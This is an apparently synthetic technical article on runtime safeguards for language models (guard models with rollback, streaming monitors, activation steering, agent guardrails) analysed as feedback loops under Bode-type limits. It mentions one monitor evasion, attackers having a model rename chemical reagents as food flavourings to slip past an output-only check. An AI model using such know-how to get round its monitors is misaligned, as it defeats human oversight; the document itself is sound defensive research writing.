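# Performance limits of feedback-based runtime safety controllers for AI systems

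## Runtime safeguards and feedback loops

A runtime safeguard is any mechanism that monitors or changes the behaviour of an AI model during use, without retraining it. Companies that offer language models to the public usually run several. Some block a dangerous request before the model answers, some score the answer as the model generates it, and some alter the model's internal state. Many of them look like feedback loops, in which a measurement leads to a correction and the next measurement picks up the effect of that correction. Bechhoefer, in *Control Theory for Physicists*, traces the mathematical theory of feedback to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on the governors that kept steam engines at a steady speed. Part of that theory concerns limits that no feedback loop can overcome, however well designed.

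The safeguard in *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this might matter for language models. It attaches a second model, a guard, to a chatbot. A buffer hides the chatbot's latest 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the user. After every 20 new tokens, the guard scores the user's request and the whole reply so far as safe or unsafe. If the score is unsafe, the system deletes the buffered tokens and makes the chatbot write that passage again under some corrective influence, up to five times.

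Making the guard stricter, so that fainter signs of harm trigger a rewrite, should reduce the amount of harmful text that reaches users. But the guard will probably also interrupt more harmless replies, the rewritten passages may be worse than the originals, and each rewrite makes the user wait for another 40 tokens. A better guard might avoid these problems, or it may be that any loop that reduces one kind of error must increase another.

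### How a language model generates text

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats. Each token becomes input for all the later ones, so an early mistake or correction can influence the rest of the reply.

A second sequence runs inside each of these steps. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe it in the notation that control theorists use. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, x(1), and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers twice: an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately. Written compactly, layer k computes

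x(k+1) = f(x(k)),

with a different function f at each layer, and the model converts the last layer's output into the next token. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and the running sum to which the layers add the residual stream. A "step" can therefore mean a layer or a token. For an agent, meaning a model that uses tools such as a browser or a file system to carry out a task, it can also mean an action, which takes many tokens to write and changes the environment that the model sees next.

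A safeguard can act at four points. Before generation starts, it can read the whole prompt and block or edit it. At any layer and token, a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can detect properties such as harmful intent in the model's activations, and other software can overwrite them. A safeguard can also withhold, cut off or replace the output text. When an agent proposes a tool call, a safeguard can inspect the command before it runs.

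How quickly a correction can follow a measurement depends on how the controller is implemented. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that runs probes inside a model while it serves live requests. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can abort a reply before the next token, but it slows every step by roughly the number of activations it reads multiplied by the time needed to copy and score each one. An asynchronous probe runs alongside generation and adds no delay, but it can only observe. Even inline probes are sometimes late, because the serving engine vLLM processes many users' requests in one pass and checks for aborted requests only between passes, so at least one extra token comes out after the probe has fired.

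### The main kinds of safeguard

An input filter scores the prompt and blocks it if the score is too high. In agents, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), input filters also check documents that the agent retrieves and records in its memory. Blocking a prompt saves the computation needed to generate a reply, but the score can't take into account how the model would have responded. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models. About 53% of the prompts were labeled "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful response from any of the models. Part of the gap comes from the labels, since some of the source datasets used "malicious" for attempts to hijack a model's instructions and others used it for harmful requests. A filter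 that blocked every prompt with that label would mostly block exchanges that would have ended harmlessly.

An output filter checks the finished reply, so it has better evidence than an earlier check would. However, it can act only after the system has used the compute to generate the full text.

Streaming monitors sit between the two and score the reply while the model is still writing it. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) scores each token using the prompt and the earlier tokens, and ends the reply once it has counted k harmful ones; a smaller k makes it stricter. When Mishra and colleagues gave their classifiers only the first 30% of a response, they reached about 85–95% of their full-response accuracy score. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor to forecast harm. Its training targets are the average harmfulness of many sampled continuations of a partial reply,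 so the monitor can flag a reply before the model has written anything harmful.

Deployed systems combine these pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that attackers could get past a monitor that checked only outputs by having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The researchers replaced the monitor with a classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model produces them. To save compute, their final system screens all traffic with a lightweight probe on the model's activations and escalates only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

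Activation steering changes a model's activations during generation to strengthen or weaken a behaviour, rather than blocking anything. In the usual procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, average the activations for each set at each layer, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, r(k), is the steering vector for layer k. One method then replaces the layer's activation x(k) with x(k) + αr(k), where α sets the strength. Another removes the component of x(k) along r(k).

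Safeguards for agents commonly use a retry loop. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested one on an agent that operates a desktop computer. A guardrail model inspects each proposed action. If it blocks the action, it returns a short explanation and the agent proposes another from the same state. After three rejected proposals, the run ends. They built 45 tasks with a hazard in the environment, such as a request to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history worth keeping. Without the guardrail, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With it, unsafe completions fell to 33.3%, safe completions stayed at 62.2%, and 4.4% of runs ended without a result. These differences come from only three runs. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one, halted another unsafe run, and halted one that would have succeeded.

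*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a similar loop that calls in a human when the retries run out. Returning feedback to the agent seems to work better than aborting the run. In the experiments of *ToolSafe* (2026), guardrails that aborted a run on detecting danger made agents safer but less useful, while returning feedback made them safer and more useful. OpenAI lists monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorized activity among the safeguards it added for GPT-6 Astra.

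### The parts of a control loop

Control engineers use the same few terms for very different machines, and a thermostat illustrates them. In the vocabulary of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*, the room is the plant (the system under control), the thermometer is the sensor, and the furnace is the actuator (the part that acts on the plant). The controller compares the thermometer reading with the chosen temperature, or set-point, and determines how much heat to supply. Open doors, cold weather and a crowd of guests are disturbances, which push the temperature away from the set-point. The difference between the temperature and the set-point is the error, and the gain is how strongly the controller reacts to an error of a given size.

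The same parts can be found, with some goodwill, in the safeguards above.

| Part | Thermostat | Chatbot with guard and rollback | Activation steering | Agent retry loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Room | Chatbot | The model's layers | Agent with its tools |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Guard model's score | Measured activations | Guardrail's label for a proposed action |
| Controller | Rule from reading to heat | Rule that triggers a rewrite | Rule that sets the added vector | Rule that blocks an action and returns feedback |
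| Actuator | Furnace | Rollback and rewriting | Change to the activations | Block and feedback message |
| Set-point | Chosen temperature | A "safe" score | Average activations of the desired behaviour | Only allowed actions |
| Disturbance | Open door, cold weather | Harmful request, unlucky choice of token | Prompt that pushes activations off target | Misleading content on the screen |
| Gain | Heat per degree of error | Strength of the corrective influence | α | No obvious counterpart |

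The control analogy is loose in places. A thermometer shows how far a room is from its target temperature, but a guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show how large the error is. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, use a different mapping that treats the model's slowness as a delay and its false statements as a disturbance. In their survey, however, the language model supervises a physical system such as a power grid, whereas with a runtime safeguard the language model is the system being controlled (the "plant").

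High gain is attractive because it reduces the effect of disturbances. Let P be the plant's response to the actuator, C the controller's gain, and D a disturbance added to the output. The feedback loop reduces the disturbance to D/(1 + PC). If PC is 9, a tenth of it remains, and the remainder approaches zero as the gain grows. Real loops do worse because measuring and acting take time. A strong correction that arrives late pushes the wrong way, and the next one has to undo it. Early governors had this fault, and engines "hunted" around the right speed without settling. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to a textbook on feedback, describes a second drawback, which is that the loop feeds the sensor's own noise into the plant. A guard that flags harmless text at random has a comparable effect on a chatbot.

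### Open loop, feedforward and closed loop

An open-loop controller applies a correction set in advance and does not adjust it based on its effect. A heating system on a timer works this way, as does a safeguard that adds the same steering vector at the same strength to every token of every reply.

Feedforward control measures the incoming disturbance and responds to it. For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer can turn up the furnace when the weather changes, before the room has cooled. Similarly, an input filter acts on the prompt before the prompt has affected the model. Usage of the term varies. *Historical Introduction*, the opening chapter of Bechhoefer's book, uses "feedforward" for open-loop control in general and "disturbance feedforward" for this narrower kind.

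In a closed loop, the correction depends on measurements that earlier corrections have affected. A thermostat is a closed loop because its thermometer registers the heat it has just supplied. A chatbot with a guard is also one when the guard scores the rewritten passage and that score determines whether another rewrite follows. Other safeguards described as closed loops may not be, so each needs to be checked.

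Feedforward is fast and cannot make a stable system unstable, but it only works on disturbances that somebody has anticipated and can measure. Feedback acts only after the controlled quantity has left its set-point, but UC Santa Barbara's *Feedforward and Ratio Control* points out that it then acts whatever the source of the disturbance, and that it needs little knowledge of the process. Bechhoefer calls unknown disturbances and unknown dynamics the major reason for using feedback. Language models have plenty of both. For example, nobody can list beforehand all the prompts that will lead a model to harmful text.

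### Proportional, integral and derivative action

Most industrial controllers build their correction from three terms, which Nicholas Minorsky analysed in 1922 for the steering of ships and similar tasks. With e(t) for the error at time t, the correction is

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫e dt + K_d de/dt,

where the three constants are gains that the engineer chooses.

The proportional term reacts to the present error. On its own, it leaves some error behind. For example, a furnace whose heat is proportional to the shortfall gives no heat when the shortfall is zero, so on a cold day the room settles slightly below the set-point. The integral term adds up past errors, so the sum and the heat both keep growing until the shortfall is gone. This tends to cause overshoot, because the accumulated sum takes time to run down. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing and reduces the heat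 when the room is warming quickly.

Nguyen and colleagues applied this scheme to activation steering by treating the model's layers as time steps. They showed that several popular steering methods amount to proportional control, and they added the integral and derivative terms.

### Frequency

The frequency of a disturbance is how fast it changes from step to step. For a room's temperature, the onset of winter is a low-frequency disturbance, and a door that people keep opening and shutting is a high-frequency one. In a chatbot's reply, a hostile instruction in the prompt may push every token the same way (low frequency), while single odd words may raise a harm score at one token and lower it at the next (high frequency).

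The distinction matters because a loop that handles one kind well may handle the other badly. Take a quantity y that should stay at zero, such as the excess of a harm score over its target. At each step t it is the sum of a disturbance d(t) and a correction u(t). The controller can measure y only after the step is over, and it then changes its correction by the full amount of the last error:

u(t) = u(t−1) − y(t−1).

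This is integral action, since the correction is a running total of past errors. Substitution gives y(t) = d(t) − d(t−1), so the remaining error is the change in the disturbance since the previous step. If the disturbance is constant (1, 1, 1, ...), the error vanishes after the first step. If it alternates (1, −1, 1, −1, ...), the error swings between 2 and −2, twice as large as with no controller, because each correction is based on the previous step's disturbance, which has since reversed.

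Halving the gain means the loop enlarges the alternating disturbance by only a third, but the effect of the constant disturbance fades more slowly, halving at each step. A feedforward controller that could measure d(t) before it took effect could cancel both disturbances exactly.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

Writers on AI safety use "trade-off" for claims of very different strength.

The strongest kind of limit is a proved law, because it applies to every controller that meets its conditions. The example above covers only one controller, and a better one might have avoided the problem. Hendrik Bode's work, published in 1945, ruled that out for a large class of feedback loops. In Bechhoefer's summary, feedback that reduces the response to disturbances at some frequencies "will inevitably boost that response at other ...". Anyone claiming that a system is exempt must show that it does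 not meet the law's conditions.

A trade-off can also come from the limits of one method. For example, proportional control leaves an error that adding an integral term removes. Hu and colleagues found another case when they steered their chatbot by contrastive decoding, which subtracts the next-token scores of a deliberately unsafe model from the chatbot's own. Applying this to every token at increasing strength cut the rate of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality of replies that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero on their scale. Most of the loss of quality came from correcting text that was already fine. When they applied the same technique at full strength only to passages that the guard had flagged, the harmful rate dropped further, to 4.57%, and overall quality was 49.63, against 0.01 for the always-on version.

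The weakest claim is the observation that existing systems with more of one desirable property tend to have less of another. The best combinations available at a given time form a trade-off frontier, which can move. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. The version that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% and also held up better against people paid to break it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding needless refusals, though the model itself had changed, not only the safeguards around it. Improvements like these prove that the old frontier was not a theoretical limit, but they do not rule one out, because a system still far from such a limit can get better on every measure at once.

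## What the classical theorems on feedback prove

Bode's theorem constrains the sensitivity function S, the factor by which feedback shrinks or enlarges a disturbance at each frequency. S is defined in terms of the loop transfer function L, which describes how a wave of a given frequency changes on one trip through the controller, the plant and the sensor. At each frequency, L is a complex number whose size is the factor by which the wave's height changes and whose angle represents the wave's shift in time.

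Suppose a disturbance d adds to the output y, and the controller pushes against whatever output it measures. Then y = d − Ly, which rearranges to y = Sd with

S = 1/(1 + L).

This is the factor 1/(1 + PC) from the thermostat vocabulary, with L in place of PC. Now remove the disturbance and let the sensor add noise n to its readings. The controller pushes against y + n, so y = −L(y + n), and the output becomes −Tn with

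T = L/(1 + L).

T is the complementary sensitivity, and the two functions always add up to one: S + T = 1.

Because S and T sum to 1, a loop that removes nine-tenths of a disturbance at some frequency (S = 0.1) copies nine-tenths of the sensor's noise at that frequency into the output (T = 0.9). Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin point out in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (1997) that the sizes of S and T can never both be below 1/2 at the same frequency. They can both be large, though, because S and T are complex numbers. If S is 0.5 + 2i and T is 0.5 − 2i, the loop roughly doubles both the disturbance and the noise.

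Engineers usually settle the conflict by frequency, making L large for slow changes, where disturbances matter most, and small for fast ones, where sensor noise and errors in the model of the plant dominate. The equation S + T = 1 doesn't restrict this arrangement because it holds at each frequency separately, but Bode's integral links the values of S across frequencies.

### Bode's integral in continuous time

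For a loop that runs continuously, the theorem states that

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ),

where ω is the frequency in radians per second and the pᵢ are the unstable poles of L. A pole is a built-in rate of growth or decay: a system with a pole at p, left to itself, has a component that changes like e^(pt). The pole is unstable if its real part is positive, because that component then grows without limit.

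The logarithm of |S| is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If L has no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero and the areas of suppression and amplification are equal. Each unstable pole adds to the area of amplification. The control engineer Gunter Stein compared ln|S| to dirt that a designer can shovel from one frequency to another but can't get rid of.

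The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The loop is linear (doubling all inputs doubles all outputs) and time-invariant (it follows the same rule at all times), with one measured quantity and one correction.
- The closed loop is stable.
- The controller does not hide an unstable pole of the plant by cancelling it.
- L responds gradually to sudden changes. Either it is a ratio of polynomials with at least two more poles than zeros, or it has at least one more pole than zeros and also contains a pure delay.

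The last condition excludes some textbook loops. Seron and colleagues give the example L = K/(s + 1), a simple plant under proportional control, for which |S| is below 1 at every frequency and the integral is −πK/2. In their 2019 companion papers on continuous and discrete time, both titled *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through an intermediate case, L = (s + 1)/s². This loop amplifies disturbances above 1 radian per second, but the area of suppression exceeds the area of amplification by π/2.

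This exemption is unreliable in practice. By the second branch of the condition, adding a pure delay to K/(s + 1), however short, brings the integral back to zero as long as the loop stays stable. The amplification then appears at very high frequencies, where the simple model was inaccurate.

The integral runs over frequencies up to infinity, so a zero integral would in principle let a designer offset deep suppression with amplification of a fraction of a percent, spread over an enormous range. According to Seron and colleagues, limited bandwidth prevents this. Real actuators and sensors stop responding at some frequency, and all the amplification has to fit below it.

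Stein's example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings whose pitch was unstable, with a pole at 6 per second at the design point. Grauer (2025) of NASA reconstructs the calculation in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*. Stein assumed that the controls could act on frequencies up to 40 radians per second and that the aircraft needed good performance up to 3. He let |S| rise linearly to a peak M at 3, stay at M until 40, and equal 1 beyond that. The integral then gives 40 ln M − 3 = 6π, so M is about 1.73. A peak below 1.31 would have guaranteed the phase margin (roughly, the tolerance for extra lag) that military specifications required, though a design with a higher peak might still have met the requirement. By Stein's account, the design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, when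 a back-of-the-envelope calculation would have shown that the requirement was marginal for all of them.

Grauer's re-examination supported the law more than the forecast. For three successive versions of one X-29 control loop, the computed integral was 9.5872, which is π times that model's unstable pole. But the integral fixes only the total, and predicting the peak also requires knowing the bandwidth over which that total can be spread. The X-29 bandwidth figure of 40 radians per second turned out to depend on the control law as well as the hardware. When Grauer applied the same method to a newer aircraft, the X-59, using a plausible bandwidth of 25 radians per second, it predicted lower peaks than detailed models did. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise for design.

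### The discrete-time version

In a loop that works in steps, the room is fixed. No signal can change faster than by reversing at every step, so the frequency θ runs only from 0 (constant) to π (alternating). The theorem becomes

(1/π) ∫₀^π ln|S(e^(jθ))| dθ = Σ ln|pᵢ|.

The average of ln|S| over all frequencies equals the sum of ln|p| over the unstable poles of L, so it is zero if L is stable. A pole p multiplies its component by p at every step, so it is unstable if |p| is greater than 1.

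The conditions on linearity, stability and hidden cancellations still apply. The condition on gradual response becomes the simpler requirement that the loop be strictly causal, meaning the correction at each step uses only measurements from earlier steps. Variants exist for nonlinear loops and for finite runs.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a proof that needs little more than algebra. Here z is a shift of one step, which equals e^(jθ) at frequency θ. S is a fraction whose numerator is a product of factors (z − p), one for each pole p of L, and whose denominator is a product of the same number of factors (z − q), one for each pole q of the closed loop. The average of ln|e^(jθ) − a| over all frequencies is zero if |a| is at most 1, and ln|a| if it is larger. The closed loop is stable, so every q lies within the unit circle and adds nothing to the average of ln|S|. The stable poles of L add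 nothing either, so the average is the sum of ln|p| over the unstable poles of L.

This argument does not depend on how the controller was chosen, so the result applies to every linear controller that meets the conditions. The result also includes the controller's own poles, so an unstable controller makes the limit stricter.

Emami-Naeini and de Roover extend the result to loops that control several quantities at once. In these loops S is a matrix, and the law applies to its determinant. Because the determinant measures the combined effect on all the quantities, amplification in one can offset suppression in another, even at the same frequency.

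### A loop that helps and a loop that must amplify

Take L = 0.9/(z − 0.9), which is stable because its pole is 0.9. Then

S = (z − 0.9)/z.

Dividing by z means looking one step back, so the remaining error is y(k) = d(k) − 0.9d(k−1). In effect, the controller subtracts nine-tenths of the previous disturbance from the current one. At the lowest frequency, z = 1 and S = 0.1, and at the highest, z = −1 and |S| = 1.9. The loop suppresses roughly the lowest 35% of frequencies and amplifies the rest, and the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is exactly zero.

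That sounds like a poor bargain, but whether it is depends on the disturbance. Suppose the disturbance drifts, so that each value is nine-tenths of the last one plus a fresh random shock w(k) with variance 1:

d(k) = 0.9d(k−1) + w(k).

Without control, the variance of the error is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.26. With control, the error is d(k) − 0.9d(k−1), which is just w(k), so the variance falls to 1, a reduction of about four-fifths. The variance falls because the drift has most of its power at low frequencies, which the loop suppresses, and little at high frequencies, which the loop amplifies. At the lowest frequency the power falls from 100 to 1, and at the highest it rises from 0.28 to 1.

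So a large net gain is possible despite the waterbed effect. The theorem conserves the average logarithm of S, which weights every frequency equally whether or not any disturbance occurs there, but harm, cost and variance depend more on some frequencies than on others.

A strictly causal controller chooses its correction for step k before the shock w(k) arrives, so it cannot reduce the variance below 1. If the disturbance consists only of independent shocks, with no drift, the best controller makes no correction and leaves the variance at 1, while the same loop raises it to 1.81.

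An unstable plant changes the sums. With L = 1.5/(z − 1.5), the sensitivity is

S = (z − 1.5)/z,

which is 0.5 for the slowest errors and 2.5 for the fastest. The average of ln|S| is now ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the loop suppresses only 23% of frequencies. Without feedback, however, any error in this plant would grow by half at every step until something broke. The amplification is the price of stabilizing it, and no linear, strictly causal controller can avoid paying.

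### How high the peak must rise

The average also sets a minimum for the worst amplification. Suppose a designer wants |S| to be at most ε on a fraction f of the frequencies, and let M be the highest value of |S| on the others. For a stable plant under a stable controller, the average of ln|S| is zero, and it can't exceed the value it would have if |S| sat at its upper limit everywhere:

0 ≤ f ln ε + (1 − f) ln M.

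Solving for M gives

M ≥ (1/ε)^(f/(1−f)).

If a controller cuts errors to a tenth (ε = 0.1) on a fifth of the frequencies (f = 0.2), the peak error amplification is at least 10^0.25, or 1.78. Unstable poles p₁, p₂, ... multiply this bound by |p₁p₂...|^(1/(1−f)). The bound rises steeply as the controller suppresses errors over a wider range of frequencies.

| Fraction of frequencies suppressed | Errors halved, stable plant | Errors cut to a tenth, stable plant | Errors cut to a tenth, one pole at 1.5 |
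|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.78 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 10,000 | about 76,000 |

These are minimum values. A controller reaches them only if it spreads the amplification evenly over the remaining frequencies, and simple controllers have much higher peaks. For example, the loop with S = (z − 0.9)/z at least halves errors on the lowest 17% of frequencies. The minimum peak amplification for that reduction is 1.15, but this loop's peak is 1.9.

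The top row matters as much as the bottom one. On a stable plant, strong suppression in a narrow band requires almost no amplification at other frequencies. The law therefore allows a designer to suppress disturbances very well if their frequencies are known, but not if the controller must guard against every frequency.

### Controllers that act on the current measurement

Strict causality is easy to overlook, and dropping it changes the result. If the loop can measure an error and correct it within the same step, the average becomes

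average of ln|S| = Σ ln|pᵢ| + ln|S(∞)|.

S(∞) equals 1/(1 + L(∞)) and is the share of a sudden shock that remains in the step when it arrives. In a strictly causal loop, the whole shock remains in that step, so S(∞) is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the extra term vanishes. If the loop removes part of the shock within that step, the term is negative, and the average can be negative too.

The simplest case is the ideal high-gain loop, with L = 9 and no delay. S is then 0.1 at every frequency, so reducing error at some frequencies does not increase it at others. If the same correction arrives one step late, S becomes z/(z + 9), which is unstable. The controller overcorrects, and the error grows ninefold, with alternating sign, at every step. With a one-step delay, a purely proportional controller on this plant needs a gain below 1 to be stable, so it can't even halve a constant error.

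Published theorems do not always specify precisely which loops they cover. Emami-Naeini and de Roover state their discrete theorem for "proper" loops, which include loops that act on the current measurement, but their proof works only for strictly causal loops.

Some plants first move the wrong way when pushed. For these plants, L has a zero outside the unit circle (in continuous time, in the right half of the complex plane), and S equals 1 at that zero whatever the controller does. Seron and colleagues derive from this a second integral, which weights frequencies according to the position of the zero. The weighted average of ln|S| can't be negative, even if the controller acts without delay. In continuous time the weights also fade at high frequencies, so the designer can't spread the amplification thinly over an unlimited range. Seron and colleagues credit Francis and Zames with first recognizing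 the waterbed effect, in 1984, in plants of this kind.

### Avoiding the trade-off for repeating disturbances

Some recent work tries to avoid the trade-off for particular disturbances. Muramatsu (2026), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, considers disturbances that nearly repeat, such as the ripple in a motor's torque or the friction in a robot arm that repeats the same movement. The controller estimates the current disturbance from signals stored during the previous cycle and subtracts the estimate. Its sensitivity has deep notches at the repetition frequency and its multiples.

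Conventional controllers of this type amplify disturbances at frequencies between the notches. Muramatsu shows that the new design can avoid this. Widening the notches makes the integral of ln|S| more negative, and with suitable settings |S| stays at or below 1 at every frequency up to the highest the sampling can represent. Numerical integration for seven settings agreed with the formulas.

This is consistent with Bode. Existing theorems did not cover the controller, because its delays mean that L is not a ratio of polynomials in continuous time, but Muramatsu's values match the right-hand sides of the classical formulas. In the discrete version, the loop acts on the current measurement, so L(∞) is not zero and the extra term is negative. If each reading came one step late and the loop remained stable, the average would be zero.

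The gain from the exemption is also modest. In one setting, with samples every millisecond, the average of ln|S| is −0.087, so |S| is typically about 0.92. Most of the benefit comes from concentrating suppression at the frequencies where the disturbance occurs. Muramatsu adds that a negative integral does not rule out amplification at some frequencies, and that amplification reappears when the filter settings are badly chosen.

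### Unstable plants with delay

A controller can manage delay or instability alone, but the combination limits its performance more severely. If a plant has an unstable pole p and the loop has a delay τ, the peak of |T| is at least e^(pτ). An error grows by exactly this factor during the delay, before the controller can respond to it.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove the bound in a few lines. At the pole, L is infinite, so T equals 1. The delay contributes a factor of e^(−pτ) there, so the rest of T must equal e^(pτ). A stable function of this kind can't be larger at a point in the right half-plane than its highest value on the boundary, which is made up of the ordinary frequencies. The delay shifts waves without changing their height, so |T| must reach e^(pτ) at some frequency.

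In discrete time, the corresponding bound is that T has a peak of at least |p|^δ for a delay of δ steps. This follows from an integral for T in the book by Seron and colleagues. In the unstable example above, T is 1.5/z, so the loop magnifies sensor noise by a factor of 1.5 at every frequency, which is exactly the minimum for a delay of one step. A delay of five steps would raise the minimum to 7.6.

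Leong and Doyle use the example of a person balancing a stick on one hand. The stick is the plant, the eyes are the sensor, and the brain is the controller. They treat the stick as a pendulum on a cart that moves along a line, a model they themselves call grossly oversimplified. Its unstable pole is

p = √((M + m)g/(Ml)),

where M is the effective mass of the arm (3.25 kg), m is that of the stick (0.1 kg), g is the acceleration due to gravity, and l is two-thirds of the stick's length. The delay from seeing to moving is about 0.3 seconds.

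For a stick 1.5 metres long, p is 3.2 per second, and by the bound the person must magnify some errors of vision by a factor of at least 2.6. For a stick of 37.5 centimetres, p is twice as large and the minimum factor is 6.7. Short sticks are harder to balance because they fall faster, while the person's eyes are no quicker. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the minimum for the short stick would drop to 3.6. The mass of the stick hardly matters, and by this measure a 20 kg gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick of the same length.

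Where the person looks matters even more. Someone who sees only a low point on the stick can miss swings in which the stick turns but that point stays still. In the model, looking low adds a zero q in the right half-plane, which multiplies the bound by |(p + q)/(p − q)|. Looking a third of the way up the 1.5-metre stick raises the bound from 2.6 to about 16. Halving the stick's length while looking near the top raises it only to 3.9. Leong and Doyle suggest trying this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of the upper part.

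With no delay and a good view of the stick, the bound on T falls to 1, which is no restriction. The unstable pole still adds to the integral for S, but a fast enough loop can spread the resulting increase in S over a wide range of frequencies. Quicker reactions, a longer stick or a better place to look will lower the bound, but practice at a given delay can only bring a person closer to it.

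## The case that the limits carry over to language models

Some researchers argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, should be treated as a control problem. They start from the weakness of open-loop methods, which set a model's behaviour in advance through training. Small errors can then grow when the model meets situations its developers didn't foresee, or keeps learning after release. Feedback can correct such errors even if nobody predicted them.

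Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which makes results hard to generalise or compare, and that control theory could give the field a common mathematical language. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from the physical hardware to the society around it, each with its own measurements and controls. A toy example links two of them. Training changes the model's weights w by

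w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t),

where u is the chosen update and ξ is noise from training on small random batches of data. A safety score, such as toxicity, is a linear function of the weights plus more noise. Textbook formulas then give the controller that keeps the score near its target at the lowest cost.

One objection is that real models have billions of parameters and are far from linear. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control are meant for systems that engineers know only roughly, and that even approximate models can yield useful safety bounds. Another objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Perrier replies that this affects every method based on optimisation, and that control theory at least has tools for planning against attempts to exploit the measure.

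That answer doesn't fully address the sensor problem. A feedback loop drives the sensor's reading toward the set-point, and the real quantity follows only if the sensor is accurate. Nobody has a precise set-point for aligned behaviour or a reliable way to measure a model's distance from it. Anyone who had both could train the weights toward the set-point directly, so a controller would add little. Robust control tolerates errors of limited size, but somebody has to establish the limit. Du and Chan, who survey language models that supervise physical systems, conclude that current methods cannot reliably bound a model's output error. The stability guarantee they use as a template requires such a bound, and they call finding one the most important open theoretical problem in their field.

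The sensor problem weakens the case for guarantees but not for limits. A guarantee needs an upper bound on the disturbances. The theorems below need no such bound, and most of them hold even when the controller has a perfect sensor. A poor sensor only makes the loop perform worse than these limits.

As of December 2026, however, nobody seems to have published a theorem like Bode's about safeguards for language models. Perrier's paper does not contain one, and the nearest results concern other limits. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) derives conditions for controlling AI agents at runtime. One condition is that, for reversible violations, the average detection time plus the reaction time must be shorter than the time the violation takes to escalate. This resembles the relation between delay and growth in stick balancing, but it involves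 no waterbed effect. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) bounds how much information a human feedback channel must carry to reach a target level of risk. The argument that Bode's limits apply to language models therefore has to rely on general theorems about feedback.

### A reply of finite length

Bode's integral applies to a feedback loop that follows the same linear rule forever. A chatbot's reply eventually ends, and the model's response to a correction depends on what it has already written. A short argument from linear algebra removes the need to assume an unchanging rule or an endless loop.

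Suppose a reply has T steps. Write the disturbances as a list d = (d1, ..., dT) and the remaining errors as a list y of the same length. As before,

y = d − Ly,

but L is now a T-by-T matrix. The entry in row i and column j gives the effect of the error at step j on the correction at step i. If the loop is strictly causal, an error affects only later steps, so all the non-zero entries of L lie below the diagonal. The matrix I + L then has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, which is 1. Since S is the inverse of I + L,

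det S = 1.

This holds for any entries below the diagonal. The gains can differ at every token, and the loop doesn't have to be stable.

The determinant is the factor by which a matrix changes volume, so feedback turns the set of possible disturbances into a set of possible errors with the same volume, though usually a different shape. A ball of disturbances becomes an ellipsoid, and the ratios of its half-axes to the ball's radius are the singular values of S. These singular values multiply to 1, so if the loop shrinks some patterns of disturbance, it must enlarge others.

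The smallest example has two steps. The controller cannot do anything about the first disturbance, and at the second step it subtracts the error it has just seen:

S(d1, d2) = (d1, d2 − d1).

A persistent disturbance (1, 1) becomes (1, 0), which shrinks its length from 1.41 to 1. An alternating disturbance (1, −1) becomes (1, −2), which increases its length from 1.41 to 2.24. The singular values are 0.618 and 1.618, and their product is 1. The pattern that shrinks most is roughly (1, 1.62), and the pattern that grows most is roughly (1, −0.62).

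*Convex Structured Controller Design* (2013) uses the same argument for loops that control several quantities at each step. The matrix then consists of blocks, and its determinant is a constant c that the controller cannot change. The largest singular value equals c divided by the product of the others, so reducing the others increases it. The paper describes this as a generalization of Bode's integral.

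Patterns across the reply replace the frequencies in Bode's theorem, and the same lower bounds on the worst amplification apply. For example, a controller that cuts errors to a tenth of their size in 50 independent patterns of a 100-token reply must enlarge the errors in some other pattern at least tenfold.

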